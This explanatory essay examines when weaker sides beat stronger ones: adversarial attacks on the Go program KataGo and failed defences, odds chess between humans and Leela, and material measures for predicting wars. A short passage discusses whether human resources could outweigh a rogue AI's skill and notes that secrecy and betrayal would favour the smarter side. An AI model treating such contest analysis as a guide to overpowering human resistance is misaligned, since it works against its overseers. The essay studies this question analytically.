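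KataGo has many opportunities to save the ring, for instance by connecting it to safe stones elsewhere. It usually doesn't take them, since for most of the game its network estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent. Often the estimate drops sharply only one move before the capture. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website with records of the games, the estimate can stay high for many moves after KataGo's position has become hopeless.

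Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert among the researchers, studied the attacker's games and learned to set the trap himself, without a computer's help during play. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that people unconnected with the research ran on an online server. He also won after giving the bot a head start of nine stones. Wang and colleagues say that a human professional with that advantage would win virtually every game against any opponent.

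Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero, another superhuman program, when it was playing at 100,000 visits per move, and other people have used the trap against several more. The trained attacker did much worse against programs it had never practised on, winning 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. But even 3.5 per cent is surprisingly high for a program that loses to amateurs. ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals, and the Elo formula would rate a player who scores 3.5 per cent against it only about 580 points lower.

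Wang and colleagues present these results as evidence against the idea that contests involving highly capable players are mostly transitive. The spinning-top claim may be wrong about Go on a full-sized board. The evidence from the 3×3 board could not have shown this, because that board has no room for a ring with one group inside and another outside. It seems at least as plausible that the claim is right and KataGo is still far enough from perfect play to be in the wide part of the top, where cycles are common. Either way, a forecaster cannot assume that cycles are rare among programs just because those programs are far better than any human.

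### Three attempts to repair the weakness

A person can avoid the trap after seeing it once, so we might expect a program to learn to avoid it easily too. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences by training new attackers against each.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, had already adopted the first defence. From December 2022, he started a small share of KataGo's games against itself, 0.08 per cent at first and later a few tenths of a per cent, from positions in which the trap was under way. This worked against the original attacker, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version of KataGo playing at only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47 per cent of 400 games against the same version at 4,096 visits.

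Tseng and colleagues trained an attacker to beat a December 2023 version of KataGo. Wu added positions from its games to KataGo's training data, and they then trained another attacker that beat the May 2024 version by building a larger ring. They report that further training raised an attacker's win rate against this defence from zero to 92 per cent, with only 8 per cent of the compute used for the defence. They also found an unrelated weakness in which KataGo, in certain positions, gives away two stones for no reason and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating earlier positions. An attacker that exploited this needed 6 per cent as much compute as KataGo.

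For the second defence, they trained attacker and defender in turn for nine rounds. The defender played 18 per cent of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. With a modest amount of search, each defender won more than 95 per cent of its games against the attacker it had trained against. But the ninth attacker still often beat the last defender, using 26 per cent as much compute. So did another attacker that had taken no part in the nine rounds, using less than 5 per cent.

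The third defence was a different kind of network. KataGo and the other vulnerable programs all used convolutional networks, which process the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local method of judging whether a group is safe, which might fail for large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a program based on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. This program also fell into the trap, although it won two of three games against professionals and they estimate that it plays at the level of top humans when it searches 32,768 positions per move.

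| Defended program | Attack | Search per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds | Cyclic, ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Defender after nine rounds | Cyclic, outside attacker | 512 | 81% |
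| Defender after nine rounds | Cyclic, outside attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

None of the defences stopped a newly trained attacker, but the first two made attacks harder. The original KataGo lost almost every game at 4,096 visits. After nine rounds of training, the attack trained with less compute failed at that setting, and the one trained with more won less than half of its games at 65,536 visits. Blocking a known attack also takes less compute than finding a new one. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training the defenders. Wang and colleagues think it plausible that with much more training of this kind, exploiting KataGo could eventually take too much compute to be practical.

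Human players found the defended versions harder too. *Positional adversarial training*, a page on the same website as the game records, describes Pelrine's attempts against the KataGo of December 2023. He exploited the two-stone weakness when the program used almost no search, but failed at 256 and 512 visits. He needed more than 20 attempts to beat it with the first of the new cyclic attacks, at 512 visits, partly because KataGo tended to detect the danger just in time. To get round this, he made his last preparatory move threaten a valuable capture elsewhere, so that it looked natural even to a player who had not seen the trap. The attack with the larger ring was easier, and he won at 4,096 visits after two failures. These are single wins, so they show that a person can still beat the defended program, but not how often.

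### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

The newest version of KataGo that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, and no comparable test of a network from 2025 or 2026 appears to have been published. In 2026 KataGo's developers released a transformer-based network, which AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* describes as significantly stronger and less likely to misread complicated fights. AI Sensei sells Go analysis that uses KataGo, and its announcement does not address the cyclic trap.

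There is some reason to expect defences to improve. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* reports that a network with both convolutional and transformer layers defended better against the original attacker than a purely convolutional one. But so far, success against an old attacker has been a poor guide to success against a new one, and the vision transformer of Tseng and colleagues lost 78 per cent of its games to an attacker trained to beat it. A determined attacker would therefore probably find a weakness in the current KataGo too, at least at moderate levels of search.

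KataGo lost a public match for other reasons in July 2026, when Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in Seoul with a head start of two stones (*Humans strike back*, The Korea Times, 2026). Accounts of the match describe careful conventional play and mention no cyclic trap. In the second game, the players followed a known sequence of more than 50 moves, which settled a quarter of the board. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*, this left less room for complications, which suited Shin because he was already ahead.

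The time limits also favoured Shin. He had five hours per game and then 30 seconds per move, according to the Chinese newspaper report *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026). KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate while he was thinking.

The match is weak evidence about the size of the gap, because a player with only a one-in-three chance of winning each game would still win at least two out of three 26 per cent of the time. Shin said afterwards that he was not confident of beating KataGo consistently with the same head start. International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* reports that before the match he had called an even game against AI impossible to win at present.

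He did point to one weakness, that KataGo does not take desperate risks when it is behind. If he is right, it was giving up the extra chances that riskier play offers a losing side. This fault is much milder than the cyclic trap, but a rating based on even games would not show it either.

### What the upset required

The attack on KataGo depended partly on facing an opponent that didn't learn, a condition that many contests don't offer. The attacker kept learning while the frozen copy of KataGo played the same way no matter how often it lost. Once KataGo's training included the attack, the attack stopped working, and restoring it took about half as much compute as the original had. An opponent that learned from each defeat would be much harder to exploit. Tseng and colleagues suggest a defence like this, in which the program keeps updating during an attack.

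The attacker also needed a huge amount of practice in which losing had no consequences. Many enthusiasts and professionals have used KataGo since it appeared in 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited either weakness before the trained attackers found them. Pelrine did not need the same practice, or access to the particular bot he beat, because he could learn the idea from games that another person or machine had already played against a similar program.

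A computer deserves the credit for discovering the weakness that Pelrine used to beat KataGo, but during play he had to adapt a general idea to positions he had never seen, as a chess player does with an opening prepared at home. A forecast of who will win has to account for preparation, whether it comes from the player or a computer.

The weakness also had to persist when the program searched further. Deeper search makes most mistakes in Go rarer, and it made the two-stone gift attack much less effective. The cyclic trap was less affected because the search relies on the network to evaluate the positions it reaches. If the network misjudges all of them in the same way, looking further ahead helps little until the search reaches the capture itself.

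Finally, one blind spot was enough to decide the game. The attacker plays so badly otherwise that it could win only by steering the game towards a mistake large enough to outweigh everything else KataGo did well. KataGo played into that mistake because its own estimates of the position showed no problem. An opponent who became suspicious of the strange moves and played safe for the rest of the game would have given up a few points and still won easily.

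### Average and worst-case strength

Some people concluded from the attack that Go programs had never been superhuman. Tseng and colleagues cite a discussion on the forum LessWrong titled *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. The objection has some force, because if a person can beat a program after giving it nine stones, it is odd to say without qualification that the program plays better than any human.

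A player's average strength differs from their worst-case strength. Average strength, which a rating estimates, is the player's expected score against a given population of opponents. Worst-case strength is their expected score against the opponent best suited to beat them.

Suppose that KataGo plays 1,000 opponents. It always beats 999 of them, who are ordinary players, but scores only 0.027 against the other, the trained attacker. Its average score is 0.999, which the Elo formula converts to a lead of about 1,200 points over the field. The one game against the attacker hardly affects the rating, but the rating is useless for predicting the result of that game.

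Game theorists measure a player's worst-case strength by exploitability, which is how much more the best possible opponent could gain against that player than against perfect play. Nobody can calculate this for Go, which has around 10^172 possible positions. An attack can only set an upper limit on a player's worst-case score. KataGo's worst-case score at 4,096 visits was no higher than 0.027, and a better attacker might have lowered that limit.

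KataGo was superhuman on average, but in its worst case it made blunders that an amateur would avoid. Its rating was a good reason to bet on it against professionals in ordinary even games, but did not guarantee a win against Pelrine, who beat it.

People easily avoid the traps that have beaten KataGo, but this doesn't show that people have better worst cases than programs do. A machine found those traps by playing a vast number of practice games against a frozen copy of KataGo. Nobody can do that with a professional player, so the human worst case hasn't been measured. A similar search might find other traps that beat professionals.

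Which quantity a forecaster should use depends on how the opponent came to be there. Average strength is the right guide to an opponent drawn from the usual population. The worst case matters more when the opponent has had time to study a fixed target and can choose how to play. (Whether people could ever practise like this against a far more capable AI is a separate matter.) In between, the underdog's chance of winning is

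P(upset) = p × w + (1 − p) × u

Suppose the underdog has a 1 per cent chance (p) of having found a working exploit, a 90 per cent chance (w) of winning with it, and a one in 100,000 chance (u) of winning without it. The chance of an upset is then about 0.9 per cent, and almost all of it comes from the exploit.

In a single game, a small chance of holding a working exploit looks just like the minimum chance of winning that the luck parameter gives the underdog. The two differ over a series. An underdog who wins each game by luck with a probability of 0.9 per cent has about one chance in four million of winning a best-of-seven. If the underdog instead has a 1 per cent chance of holding an exploit that wins nine games in ten, the chance of winning the series is still almost 1 per cent, because such an exploit will almost certainly win it unless the favourite adapts in time.

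It is hard to estimate p from past results. KataGo's games against ordinary opponents did not reveal the cyclic trap because those opponents had not been looking for it. A better estimate would be based on how hard people have tried to beat this particular player, what access they had, and what they found.

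## How large a head start offsets a gap in skill

A weaker player who has found no exploit can still win by starting ahead. In chess, the stronger player gives odds by removing some of their own pieces before the game starts. The custom was common in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when people often played for money, and it served as an early rating system. A "rook player" was an amateur who needed an extra rook to compete with a master. Odds also make chess convenient for experiments, because one can vary the head start between the same two players until they score equally.

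### A club player against Stockfish

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal describes removing pieces from Stockfish 14's side and playing it at its highest level on Lichess, a free chess website. He puts his own rating at about 1100 and Stockfish's at 3549. With equal pieces, the Elo formula predicts that he would score about one point in 1.3 million games.

| Missing from Stockfish's side | Games | titotal's results |
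|---|---|---|
| Queen | 10 | 9 wins |
| Two bishops | 4 | 2 wins |
| Rook | about 50 | 1 win, 1 draw |
| Knight | a few | no wins |

The samples are small, so nine wins in ten games could come from a true win rate anywhere between about 55 and nearly 100 per cent, and four games at two-bishop odds show very little. Even so, nine wins in ten are incompatible with a chance of one in 1.3 million.

Against Stockfish playing without its queen, titotal protected his pieces, avoided clever tactics, and exchanged pieces whenever he could. By the usual count, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, so titotal started with 39 points against Stockfish's 30, or 30 per cent more. If both sides lost all their knights and bishops, he would have 27 points against 18, or 50 per cent more, and Stockfish would have fewer pieces left to set traps with.

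Rook odds were much harder than you would expect from the pieces' point values. A rook is worth only one point less than two bishops, but it starts in a corner and does little until late in the game. In the opening, titotal was in effect playing Stockfish with equal material, and by the time he could use his extra rook, he had usually lost most of his lead.

He concludes that a large enough advantage in resources beats any advantage in intelligence, and he suggests that human resources might likewise outweigh a rogue AI's skill. He rejects the argument that a superior opponent must win and that the details don't matter, because by that reasoning Stockfish would have beaten him even without its queen.

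### An engine trained to play from behind

Readers of the essay objected that Stockfish was the wrong opponent. It looks for the move that does best against the strongest replies. When it is a queen down, every move loses against the strongest replies, so it has little reason to prefer a move that a human would find difficult. Its training had also included few positions of this kind. (titotal tried giving Stockfish more thinking time and still won easily at queen odds, but a deeper search for the same kind of move does not answer the objection.)

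The developers of Leela Chess Zero (Lc0, or Leela), a chess relative of the Go program Leela Zero, soon provided a better test. According to *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, they began with a setting called contempt, which makes the program expect weaker replies from its opponent. After about a year, volunteers began training separate neural networks for particular handicaps, and these were much stronger than contempt alone. Marcogio9 (2024) reports in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* that the training games for knight odds matched the earlier version of Leela against an engine that imitates strong human play.

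Even the version with contempt alone would probably have beaten titotal at queen odds. An early post by Lc0 estimated that version's strength with this handicap at about 1800 on Lichess's rapid scale. His rapid rating there was 1600, so the Elo formula gives him an expected score of about 24 per cent against it, compared with the 90 per cent he scored against Stockfish.

By December 2025 the developers believed that a human needed to be close to the standard of an International Master, the title below grandmaster, to break even at queen odds in blitz, where each player has only a few minutes. Soon after another change of network, Leela played four three-minute games at queen odds against Jaan Ehlvest, a 63-year-old grandmaster once ranked fifth in the world, and won three. Ehlvest blamed his loss mainly on moving faster than he needed to.

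The number of rating points a queen was worth therefore depended heavily on the engine. At queen odds, titotal performed about 380 points above Stockfish's rating, so the queen was worth roughly 2,800 points to him. If a player rated 2400 only breaks even with Leela in blitz at the same odds, and Leela without a handicap is about as strong as Stockfish, the queen is worth little more than 1,100 points. Titotal was right that some head start is enough, but against an opponent prepared for the handicap, it has to be much larger than his experiment suggested.

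### Knight odds against grandmasters

Knight odds have the longest record because for years they were roughly the handicap that made games between engines and grandmasters competitive. The times in the table are the human's base time for the game and the seconds added after each move.

| Date | Engine | Grandmaster | Time | Engine's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Komodo | David Smerdon | 15 min + 10 s | 1–5 |
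| 2021–22 | Komodo Dragon | Three opponents | 15 min + 10 s | 7–14 |
| March 2024 | Leela with contempt | David Navara | mostly 3 min + 2 s | 3–7 |
| 2024 | Leela trained for odds | Aleksandr Lenderman | 15 min + 10 s | 15–3 |
| December 2024 | Leela trained for odds | Awonder Liang | mostly 3 min + 2 s | 9.5–4.5 |
| January 2025 | Leela trained for odds | Joel Benjamin | 60 min + 30 s | 3–4 after seven games |
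| May 2025 | Leela trained for odds | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 min + 2 s | 14–2 |

Smerdon lost his first game against Komodo through a blunder and won the other five. Komodo Dragon, a later version, did better but still lost all three of its matches. *GM David Navara* (Sadler, 2024) links the March 2024 match to Leela's contempt feature. Contempt was not yet enough to beat a strong grandmaster, even in blitz. The trained network then beat Lenderman with 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses.

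At the same time limit, the engine's odds against a grandmaster rose from about one to two with Komodo Dragon to five to one with the trained Leela. That tenfold increase corresponds to 400 Elo points. The true improvement may have been smaller, since the match against Lenderman was unofficial and Lenderman reportedly began to play too fast after ten games.

Komodo Dragon was already far better than any human at ordinary chess, so a skill gap that was previously too small can't explain the change. Most of it probably came from preparing the engine for the handicap. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports tests in which the Leela odds programs did far better than any normal engine when giving odds to programs that imitate people. Kaufman is a grandmaster who helped write Komodo and now runs the Leela odds programs on his home computers, so he is well informed but has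 a stake in the project.

Nakamura, the first player in the world's top few to play a published series of this length, won his first game at knight odds but later lost ten in a row. His score of 12.5 per cent was still good by the standards of the time. According to Kaufman (2025), in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, other players from the world's top 50 had scored 4 per cent in 80 games against the same version, without a win.

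### Rooks, and a queen for a knight

Nakamura played two more matches in 2025. He drew one at queen odds in bullet chess, which is faster than blitz, and lost one at rook odds in blitz by 9.5 to 4.5, with two wins, five draws and seven losses. He had expected the larger handicap to help him more. Moving from knight odds to rook odds improved his performance by about 200 rating points, even though Leela's hardware was upgraded between the matches. He also moved first in eight of the 14 rook-odds games, although the player giving odds normally moves first.

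These were all fast games, but on 29 November 2025, 19 strong players met in Jerusalem to play Leela with 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move. Lc0's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 of the 31 games at rook odds. The players' average rating was 2166, so this score gave Leela a performance rating of 2321. The organisers paid prize money for wins and draws, and most of the players used real boards. Leela played at blitz speed on a home computer, in up to 12 games at once.

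That performance rating is probably too low. Twelve of the 17 players who received a rook were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players often improve faster than their ratings rise. Leela also performed better against stronger opponents, with a performance rating of 2417 against the titled players. The program is set up to play an opponent good enough to score half the points at the given odds, so it often allows an early draw by repetition if the opening goes badly. Weaker players accept the draw, while stronger ones play on and sometimes lose.

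From these games, Lc0 estimates that in slow chess a player rated about 2400 would break even at rook odds, and a player rated about 2600 at knight odds. The knight-odds figure is based on very few slow games, including one win over the highest-rated player in Jerusalem. Still, the 200-point difference between the two handicaps matches the difference between Nakamura's results.

Both comparisons suggest that a rook is not much more useful than a knight at the start of a game, whereas the usual piece values describe endgames. If removing the pawn in front of the king's bishop counts as a handicap of 1, Lc0's values are about 3 for a knight, 3.5 for a bishop, 4 for a rook and 8 for a queen. If these values can simply be added, two bishops are worth about 7, which would explain why titotal found two-bishop odds so much easier than rook odds.

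In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player who could win a 30-game blitz match in which Leela gave up its queen for the opponent's knight. Lc0's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) records that after 300 games at three minutes each, Leela had scored over 86 per cent against several International Masters and a grandmaster. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move. Titled players played more than 400 games with the extra second, and only Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster rated above 2700 in blitz, won the prize. He scored 20–14 after a losing first day. The next best, International Master Felix Xie, scored 25–32, and several other players whose ratings were above Leela's performance rating also scored below half.

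Xiong attributed his success to earlier practice in bullet games at full queen odds. This suggests that the receiver of odds can learn to use a head start, just as the giver learns to overcome it. On 21 March 2026 Kaufman opened another challenge, at two-knight odds, and predicted that winning would again take a player about as strong as Xiong.

### Why the engine avoids exchanges

An engine that starts in a losing position needs its opponent to make mistakes, and its skill consists largely in making them more likely.

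Leela first avoids the kind of exchanges that helped titotal because, as Kaufman puts it, it is better to be behind by nine to eight than by five to four. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* shows a position in which Leela retreats a knight to a worse square to avoid an exchange. An opponent as strong as Leela would probably punish the retreat, but human opponents often don't. Leela also chooses unusual pawn arrangements, where a human player's experience is less useful.

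In rock-paper-scissors, random play is safe but gains nothing from an opponent who always plays rock. The article argues that Leela likewise gives up some safety to exploit human players. Leela trained against imitations of human players, which resembles how the attacker that beat KataGo was trained, except that Leela is the stronger side and has learned the weaker side's habits.

People disagree about how much of Leela's success at giving odds depends on human habits. One member of the computer chess forum TalkChess thought that Leela's tricky moves would probably not work as well against other engines. Kaufman replied that the side that is behind should avoid exchanges, whoever the opponent is. He accepted that Leela's advantage over normal engines at giving odds is probably smaller against a traditional engine.

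A simple calculation shows how material, skill and time can replace one another. Suppose a player starts with a winning lead and has a 1 per cent chance on each move of making a mistake that loses it. Wins against Leela in the queen-for-knight challenge took more than 70 moves on average, and over 70 moves this player would avoid such a mistake 49 per cent of the time. If exchanges shorten the game to 35 moves, the figure rises to 70 per cent. A better player, or one with more time to think, might make half as many mistakes per move, which would also give 70 per cent over 70 moves. With a head start large enough to survive one mistake, the original player would succeed 84 per cent of the time over 70 moves.

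In real games, one mistake makes the next more likely, because losing part of the lead makes the rest of the game harder. In Jerusalem, Leela usually reduced its disadvantage gradually until its opponent made one serious error that made the game close, and then won through the opponent's further small errors. The five players who beat it simplified into winning endgames. Kaufman says that a human with an extra queen usually has to make a fairly obvious blunder to lose.

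The Lc0 project measured the Jerusalem players' accuracy as a percentage, which Lichess calculates by comparing their moves with an engine's analysis. Nobody won a rook-odds game with less than 97 per cent, and some players lost with 90 to 92 per cent. The project takes this to mean that winning requires near-perfect play. That may be too strong, because accuracy is partly tied to the result. A player who keeps the advantage of an extra rook until the end will win and will also have a high accuracy.

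Pablo Restrepo, a Colombian player far weaker than Nakamura, used a very different method to draw with Leela at rook odds. In July 2025 Restrepo, whose Lichess rating was 2082, posted three blitz games to the forum thread about Nakamura's match, and all three were draws. He blocked the position with pawns, which denied Leela the complications it depends on, and then spent most of his moves shuffling his king back and forth. The longest game went on this way until move 125. He may have posted only his successes, and Leela repeats moves fairly readily when it is behind, so the method may be less reliable than three draws suggest.

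### The value of thinking time

Christopher Whittington, a chess programmer, objected to the queen-for-knight challenge because players overlook simple things in blitz, and he wanted games of half an hour or an hour. Kaufman (2026) replied in *Queen for Knight challenge* that strong players rarely accept long games for small prizes, and that cheating is harder to detect in them. He agreed that time matters a great deal, and expected Leela's performance ratings to fall by several hundred points in slow games.

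The Jerusalem results give a rough measure of how much extra thinking time helps humans against Leela. Lc0 compared them with 59 blitz games at rook odds against grandmasters in the world's top 50, most played at three minutes plus two seconds per move. Leela won 39, drew 11 and lost 9, for a performance rating of 2909, about 600 points above its 2321 in Jerusalem. Leela played quickly in both, so only the humans benefited from the extra time.

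In a 60-move game, the blitz limit gives a player about five minutes and the Jerusalem limit about two hours, or 24 times as long. Each doubling of the time would be worth about 130 points if every doubling had the same effect. Replacing knight odds with rook odds is worth about 200 points, according to Lc0's estimates for slow chess. So a player might gain as much from one and a half doublings of thinking time as from that change in odds.

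Lc0 also suggests that time matters more when a player receives odds, because the gap between blitz and slow chess was larger in its odds games than the usual estimate of around 500 points. The evidence is weak, because different people played in the two sets of games. Using Leela's performance of 2417 against the titled players in Jerusalem reduces the gap to about 490 points, close to the usual estimate.

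Benjamin's match also suggests that knight odds offset more of the skill gap when the human has more time. Lc0's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) announced eight games at knight odds, with Benjamin getting an hour plus 30 seconds per move and Leela playing almost instantly. Blass's forum post in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025) quotes Kaufman's report that Benjamin led 4–3 with one game left. Lenderman, a grandmaster of about the same strength, had scored 3 out of 18 with 15 minutes. Kaufman guessed that knight odds would be an even contest for Nakamura at ten minutes plus five seconds per move.

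### The price for players of different strength

A head start is worth less to a weaker player. titotal quotes a 2008 estimate by Kaufman that an extra knight in chess is worth around a thousand rating points near International Master level. Kaufman, rated about 2400, broke even at knight odds with students rated about 1800, so the knight was worth about 600 points to them. It might be worth 50 to an average eight-year-old, because children that age lose pieces so often that one more hardly matters.

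This also means that material has no fixed value in rating points. Kaufman estimated in 2024 that Magnus Carlsen would be evenly matched in rapid games with a player rated 2200 at knight odds, 2000 at rook odds and 1400 at queen odds. The same odds have since offset much larger rating gaps against Leela's trained versions, at least in fast games.

Gillen's *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* examines a far larger number of games against ordinary Lichess users. It covers handicaps from two knights up to a queen and both rooks, and sorts the results by the human player's rating and the time limit. For each handicap, Gillen fitted a curve to the results and estimated the human rating at which Leela and its opponent would score equally. These estimates are too high for the smallest handicaps, where few players were strong enough to test Leela and Gillen had to extrapolate.

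Gillen suspects that the other estimates are also too high, perhaps by a couple of hundred points, because of who plays and how they play. People who start to win regularly tend to stop or choose a smaller handicap, while people who keep losing may find it interesting and continue. Many copy Leela's fast play and make more mistakes than they would against a person. One reader added that he had resigned more readily than usual because the games don't affect ratings and Leela always accepts a rematch. At the largest handicap, one user who had played more than a thousand games caused a spike in the results for one rating range.

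Individual reports can be biased the other way. One reader with a blitz rating of about 2470 played some 70 games at queen odds and stopped when his score passed 50 per cent. Stopping at that point makes a player look slightly better than he is, though this reader lost his first few games and had to learn a good deal to reach that score.

A reader who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess in his life played Leela, which started without its bishops and knights. He drew once by stalemate and won on his ninth attempt, after about 40 minutes in all. He knew from books and videos that a player who is ahead should exchange pieces and keep the rest defended. Exchanging pieces simplified a game that had been much too complicated for him, and his lack of skill mattered little once Leela had so few pieces left that he could check each of its possible replies before moving.

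Leela may become harder to beat at the same odds. Kaufman's *LeelaPieceOdds upgraded* reports that a new network in July 2025 added about 100 rating points on average at several handicaps, measured mainly against programs that imitate humans. Gillen expects moderate further gains, for example from a deeper search or from studying an individual opponent's past games. The head start a player needs against the current engine is therefore a minimum, because the same player could need a larger one against a better engine.

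### Head starts outside a closed game

Chess is a closed game. The rules are fixed, no pieces are hidden, and neither player can invent a new kind of piece. The weaker player has the whole head start from the first move, and an extra queen can't change sides or turn out to be fake. Both players know when the game begins, so the engine can't build up its forces in secret beforehand.

titotal recognises most of these limits. He notes that secrecy, new technology and betrayal would favour the more intelligent side, and that human generals have won battles with far smaller forces, so a 30 per cent advantage in numbers would often not be enough in the real world. But real differences in resources can also be much larger than a queen. The experiments can't tell us how these considerations balance out, because chess leaves out the means by which each side might gain.

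They also depend on extensive practice. Leela's developers could train it on any number of games at the exact handicap, and by December 2025 its odds versions had played over a million games on Lichess. Komodo, which lacked this preparation, lost to grandmasters at knight odds even though it was far stronger than they were at ordinary chess. In a one-time contest, the stronger side may have no chance to practise playing from behind, and the weaker side may not know how to use its lead.

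One reader of titotal's essay gave the example of strategy video games, where the computer often receives extra resources at higher difficulty settings and good human players still beat it reliably. Here the more skilled side overcomes a large disadvantage in resources, the reverse of titotal's queen-odds games. Both results are possible because the head start needed to offset a gap in skill can be large in one game and small in another.

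In chess, a large enough handicap always stops the stronger player from winning, because under the rules a lone king cannot give checkmate. Other contests may have no handicap that guarantees this.

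## How well material strength predicts the results of wars

A forecaster could rate states from their past wars, much as Elo rates chess players from their past games. *Modeling “Effectiveness” in International Relations* does something close to this with the Bradley–Terry model, which infers states' underlying abilities from who beat whom, using the same kind of curve as Elo's. But most states fight too rarely to have ratings as reliable as those of chess players, who play often, and an army may have changed completely since its last war. Scholars therefore usually measure the resources a state could fight with, and expect the better-supplied side to win.

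### The capability ratio

The most common measure of a state's material power is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), from the Correlates of War project, an academic collection of data on states and wars since 1816. *The Balance of Power and War*, a chapter of an online textbook, lists its six components: military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, energy consumption, total population and urban population. A state's score is the average of its shares of the six world totals. For example, a state with 10 per cent of the world's military spending, 5 per cent of its soldiers, 20 per cent of its steel, 15 per cent of its energy use, 4 per cent of its people and 6 per cent of its city dwellers has a CINC of 0.10.

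The capability ratio is one state's share of two states' combined material power:

capability ratio = CINC_A / (CINC_A + CINC_B)

Against an opponent with a CINC of 0.02, the country in the example has a ratio of 0.83. This is its share of resources, and converting it into a probability of winning requires a further assumption. A simple assumption is that the odds in favour of A are (CINC_A / CINC_B)^k, where k describes how much material matters. If k is 1, the capability ratio is the probability of winning, and a tenfold material advantage equals 400 Elo points. If k is 0, each side has an even chance in every war, whatever its resources. Only past conflicts can show which value of k is closer to the truth.

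The components suit the industrial wars of the early twentieth century better than those of today. Iron and steel output is zero in more than half of the yearly records, since many poorer countries have no steel industry. Kitchen (2026), in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, objects to national power scores because their builders have to choose and weight the components more or less arbitrarily. Military spending is an input, and corruption and veterans' pensions can raise it without adding any fighting strength. GDP can be just as misleading. When Nigeria revised its statistics in 2014, its reported GDP rose by 89 per cent overnight, but the revision did not make the country more powerful.

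### Predicting disputes that mostly have no winner

Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that the capability ratio was barely better than random guessing at predicting the outcomes of militarized disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Most of these disputes fall far short of war.

They then built a replacement from the same underlying data, the Dispute Outcome Expectations (DOE) score. According to Kenkel and Carroll's *Replication Data for: Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, they filled the gaps in the records with several sets of plausible values, trained a group of machine-learning models on each completed dataset, and combined the models' predictions. The models could use each component separately, so a ton of steel could count differently in 1990 than in 1910. For any pair of states, the score gives the probabilities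 that the first wins, that the second wins, and that neither does. Carroll and Kenkel report that it predicts outcomes an order of magnitude better than the capability ratio.

Their measure of accuracy is the proportional reduction in loss. The loss for each dispute is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome, so a confident mistake produces a large loss. The baseline forecast gives every dispute the same probabilities, based on how common each outcome is overall. The proportional reduction is the fraction by which a method's average loss is lower than the baseline's.

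Most militarized disputes end in stalemate, so predicting their outcomes is a hard test for any measure of relative power. Suppose that 80 per cent end in stalemate and each side wins 10 per cent. The table shows how much different kinds of knowledge would reduce the prediction loss.

| What the forecaster knows | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|
| The likely winner if there is one, right 60% of the time | 0.6% |
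| The likely winner if there is one, right 75% of the time | 4% |
| The winner if there is one, always right | 22% |
| Whether anyone will win, but not who | 78% |

A forecaster who picked the right winner in three-quarters of the decisive disputes would have useful knowledge but would score only slightly better than a guesser on this measure. Most of the possible improvement comes from predicting whether either side will win at all, and the capability ratio is poorly suited to that. Two great powers and two small islands can both have a ratio of 0.5, though their disputes may end very differently. The DOE models use the absolute size of both states, so they can tell such pairs apart.

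The ratio is barely better than guessing at forecasting which of the three outcomes a dispute will have, but this doesn't mean that a war between very unequal states has even odds. When Carroll and Kenkel replaced the ratio with the better score in 18 earlier analyses, the fit usually improved, including on data that the models had not seen. *The Balance of Power and War* treats the choice of measure as less important, because the various measures of power correlate strongly with one another.

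### Net resources

Michael Beckley, a political scientist, thinks the usual measures of material strength fail because they don't subtract what a country must spend on itself. A large, poor country may have a huge economy, but it uses most of its output to feed and police its own people. A review in ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled* describes his approach as a balance sheet of assets and liabilities. Few historical records allow a full balance sheet, so in *The Power of Nations* Beckley (2018) multiplies GDP by GDP per person as an approximation.

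The index measures net resources as GDP squared divided by population. If one country has twice the GDP of another and ten times the population, its net resources are only 0.4 times as large (4 divided by 10), so it ranks as the weaker country despite its larger economy. This helps explain cases such as nineteenth-century China, which lost wars to Britain and Japan although its economy was larger than theirs.

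The blogger thirdwave reran the test on wars with Beckley's public data in *The Power of Nations Code* (2021). The capability ratio accounted for 7 per cent of the variation in who won, a similar ratio based on GDP for 12 per cent, and one based on net resources for 26 per cent. The side with greater net resources won 107 of 141 cases, or 76 per cent. Each case is a pair of states, and several pairs can come from the same larger war, so the sample contains fewer separate wars than cases. The test also leaves out wars without a winner.

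The state that started the war won 99 of the 141 cases, so always picking the attacker would have been right 70 per cent of the time. Picking the state with greater net resources was right 76 per cent of the time, a gain of eight cases. The results differ greatly depending on who attacked.

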